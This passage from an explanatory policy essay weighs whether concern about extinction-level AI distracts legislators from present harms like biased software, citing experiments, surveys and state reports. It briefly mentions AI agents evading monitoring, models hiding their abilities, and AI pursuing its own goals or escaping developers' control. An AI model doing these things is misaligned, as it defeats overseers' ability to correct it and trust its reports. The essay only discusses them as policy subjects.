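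Each office received one of six emails at random. The email contained a story, expert information or, for comparison, only background on the think tank. It also presented AI either as a matter of economic and international competition or as a matter of ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked on a story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar that December.

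Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the background email, and stories raised it by 34%, so stories worked at least as well. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Offices responded equally to messages about ethics and messages about competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, and so did states with less experience of AI policy.

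A wrongful arrest is a present failure of reliability, and often of fairness too. In the experiment, emails about such harms did about as well as emails about competition with China, though this was before competition came to dominate AI policy in Washington.

The email experiment provides almost no direct evidence on whether the two concerns compete, because no email mentioned extinction or human-level AI. Each office received only one version, so the messages never competed for the same person's time. A click takes a second and doesn't commit a legislator to anything. In 2021, people warning about loss of control also had no incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to cite. If stories matter as much as expert information, that incident may have reduced the advantage that present failures get from having identifiable victims.

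A follow-up survey in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) asked state legislators how they would trade off ethics and human rights against innovation and global leadership in AI. Only 129 offices answered, about 2% of those invited. The question shows that researchers then saw innovation and global leadership, rather than extinction, as the main rival to concern about AI ethics.

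Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI bills passed in three states and found that advocates could steer AI into whichever existing policy area, such as insurance or policing, offered the best chance of success. That might reduce competition between concern about human-level AI and concern about present failures. If one committee handles biased insurance pricing and another handles emergencies caused by AI, a hearing on one need not replace a hearing on the other, although the bills would still compete for floor votes.

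There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers warned legislators about extinction and then measured what the legislators did about present failures. Researchers could run one fairly easily by briefing half of a group of offices on loss of control and, a month later, inviting all of them to a webinar on biased software. Lower attendance among the briefed offices would be evidence of displacement, while higher attendance would suggest that interest in one danger spreads to the other.

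### Checking the argument against the record

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, made an early attempt in late 2023 to check the argument against what governments, searchers and donors had done since that spring's warnings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rely on it heavily. Its main evidence was:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses, although it followed months of warnings about extinction. The Bletchley Park summit did concentrate on extreme risks, but Grunewald thought this natural for an international meeting. Climate summits likewise concentrate on warming more than on lost habitats, which countries can often deal with at home.
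- **Searches.** Google searches for people and organisations working on present harms mostly held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, more interest in existential risk went with somewhat more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and somewhat fewer for copyright.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August 2023, more than twice its 2021 grant. That November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms.

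Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak and did not think the evidence settled the question. The biggest difficulty is that ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so searches and grants for work on present harms might have grown even faster without talk of extinction. The period was also short, and a foundation's grants are weak evidence of how a government will budget. Three years later, the analysis is mainly useful as a record of the first months, when critics predicted displacement and little of it was visible.

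Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

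Swoboda and colleagues found the causal claims especially weak. ChatGPT's release explains the sharp rise in investment more simply than warnings about extinction do. Executives also dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. But Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which might do little to keep a more advanced system under control.

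Swoboda and colleagues judged the argument that concern about human-level AI displaces concern about present failures "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and that is a reason to check their reasoning carefully. Some of their evidence is also out of date. To show that politicians were not preoccupied with future AI, they pointed out that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Newsom has since signed SB 53, which covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Yet California's law on companion chatbots came into force in the same month as SB 53, so the legislature managed to deal with both.

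The timing of other laws also counts against the argument. In 2023 and 2024, when warnings about extinction were prominent, Biden issued an order that covered discrimination, the European Union adopted the AI Act, and Colorado passed its law on algorithmic discrimination. By early 2025, as *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes, talk of innovation and international competition had overshadowed the debates on both safety and ethics. Rules on present failures also lost ground. Trump revoked Biden's order, Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. If warnings about extinction had been the main obstacle to such rules, the rules should have done better once the warnings faded.

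This comparison is rough, because laws take years to write and the EU proposed its Act before ChatGPT existed. But it suggests that the promise of growth and the fear of China drew more attention away from present failures than fears of extinction did. Leach drew a similar conclusion from the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, where the promised benefits of AI seemed to make its harms look worth accepting.

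Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found that local officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, during the first wave of warnings. Across the two years, 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52% favoured checking hiring systems for bias. The survey did not require officials to choose between policies, but the results are some evidence against the idea that alarm about the future makes people indifferent to ordinary safeguards.

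### When time is scarcer than concern

People who still hold the distraction argument can reasonably reply that a legislature can examine and pass only a limited number of bills, so work on one danger can displace work on another even if voters worry about both. Surveys and search data would not show that kind of displacement.

Congress is short of staff and expertise. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees had about 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. An aide who has a week to learn about AI agents that evade monitoring will probably not also learn how landlords use AI to screen tenants.

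Legislative time was scarce in the autumn of 2026. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, members of both parties kept AI near the top of the agenda, though the chance of passing a safety law before the election looked remote. If concern about rogue agents could not produce a law in those weeks, concern about biased software was even less likely to. But Congress had not passed a major law on algorithmic discrimination in quieter years either, so it is hard to say that alarm about rogue agents displaced one in 2026.

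The best example of displacement is Britain's AI Security Institute, which dropped bias as a subject in 2025 but kept loss of control. A researcher testing whether a model hides its abilities cannot at the same time test whether it treats applicants fairly. The institute's American counterpart also dropped fairness that year but did not make loss of control a stated priority, so governments can drop fairness without replacing it with human-level AI.

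Critics also worry about which harms officials notice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that harms already on record can become less visible because of the agendas that dominate AI governance. A government whose meetings, reports and experts focus on frontier models may hear less about failures elsewhere, even if no official decides to ignore them.

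On the other hand, governments can give more time to AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) estimated that the roughly 1,000 AI bills before American state legislatures in 2025 made up about 0.4% of all state bills. Legislators could double that number and take very little time from any other subject. But passing bills is harder than introducing them. The federation cited a tracker of bills that would regulate private companies' use of AI in general, and only 6 of the 56 bills on it had passed by July.

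Human-level AI and the failures of present systems probably compete most for policymakers' attention in small specialist bodies and in the last weeks of a legislative session, where adding one subject can push out another. Nobody has shown that this displacement happens across a whole government.

### The reverse claim

Some people who fear human-level AI make the opposite complaint, arguing in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) that policymakers were neglecting existential risk. One version of this complaint blames biased or unreliable systems. These already have victims, court cases and established agencies, so dealing with them can leave officials no time to prepare for something that has not happened yet.

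The best recent evidence on this comes from American states. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, counted the risks mentioned in the 18 reports that state AI committees had published. They used the same 24 categories as the count of federal documents, and compared the reports with the research literature those categories came from.

| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research sources that mention it |
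|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 22% | 56% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% |

All but one of the reports date from 2023 or later, so most of the committees were working while warnings about extinction were in the news, but they still wrote about bias. This is some of the strongest evidence against the distraction argument, at least for the states. The committees also neglected loss of control almost completely, since Migineishvili and colleagues counted even passing mentions and found none of AI pursuing its own goals. Federal documents also contained little on the subject, though more than the state reports did.

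The reports do not show that attention to familiar harms caused the neglect of loss of control. Many committees had the job of helping their state's economy or improving its services, and across most sectors they discussed benefits in more depth than risks. Industry was also well represented. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies. Some members may have known little about loss of control, as ControlAI found was the case among British parliamentarians it briefed.

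California's 2023 report and Illinois's 2024 report were among the 18 that did not mention models evading their developers' control, but both states have since passed laws that cover it. This suggests that a state can legislate about a danger within about two years of omitting it from a report.

Newsom's 2024 veto is the clearest case of a policymaker citing other risks as a reason not to act on catastrophic ones. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. He also feared that the bill would burden California's AI companies, and people outside his office can't tell which reason mattered more.

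Attention to present failures may also help officials prepare for human-level AI. ControlAI's campaigners noticed that sexualised deepfakes led some British parliamentarians to learn more about AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse, so reducing those harms is a form of preparation. Some technical work is useful for both purposes. *Mind the Gap!* pairs research on transparency, which helps people challenge unfair decisions, with research on interpretability, which might reveal what a more dangerous model is doing.

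An official who discovers that a vendor exaggerated the accuracy of its benefits software has good reason to distrust an AI company's own safety tests. But checking benefits software and checking a frontier model take different staff, so a government that wants to do both needs to pay for two sets of staff.
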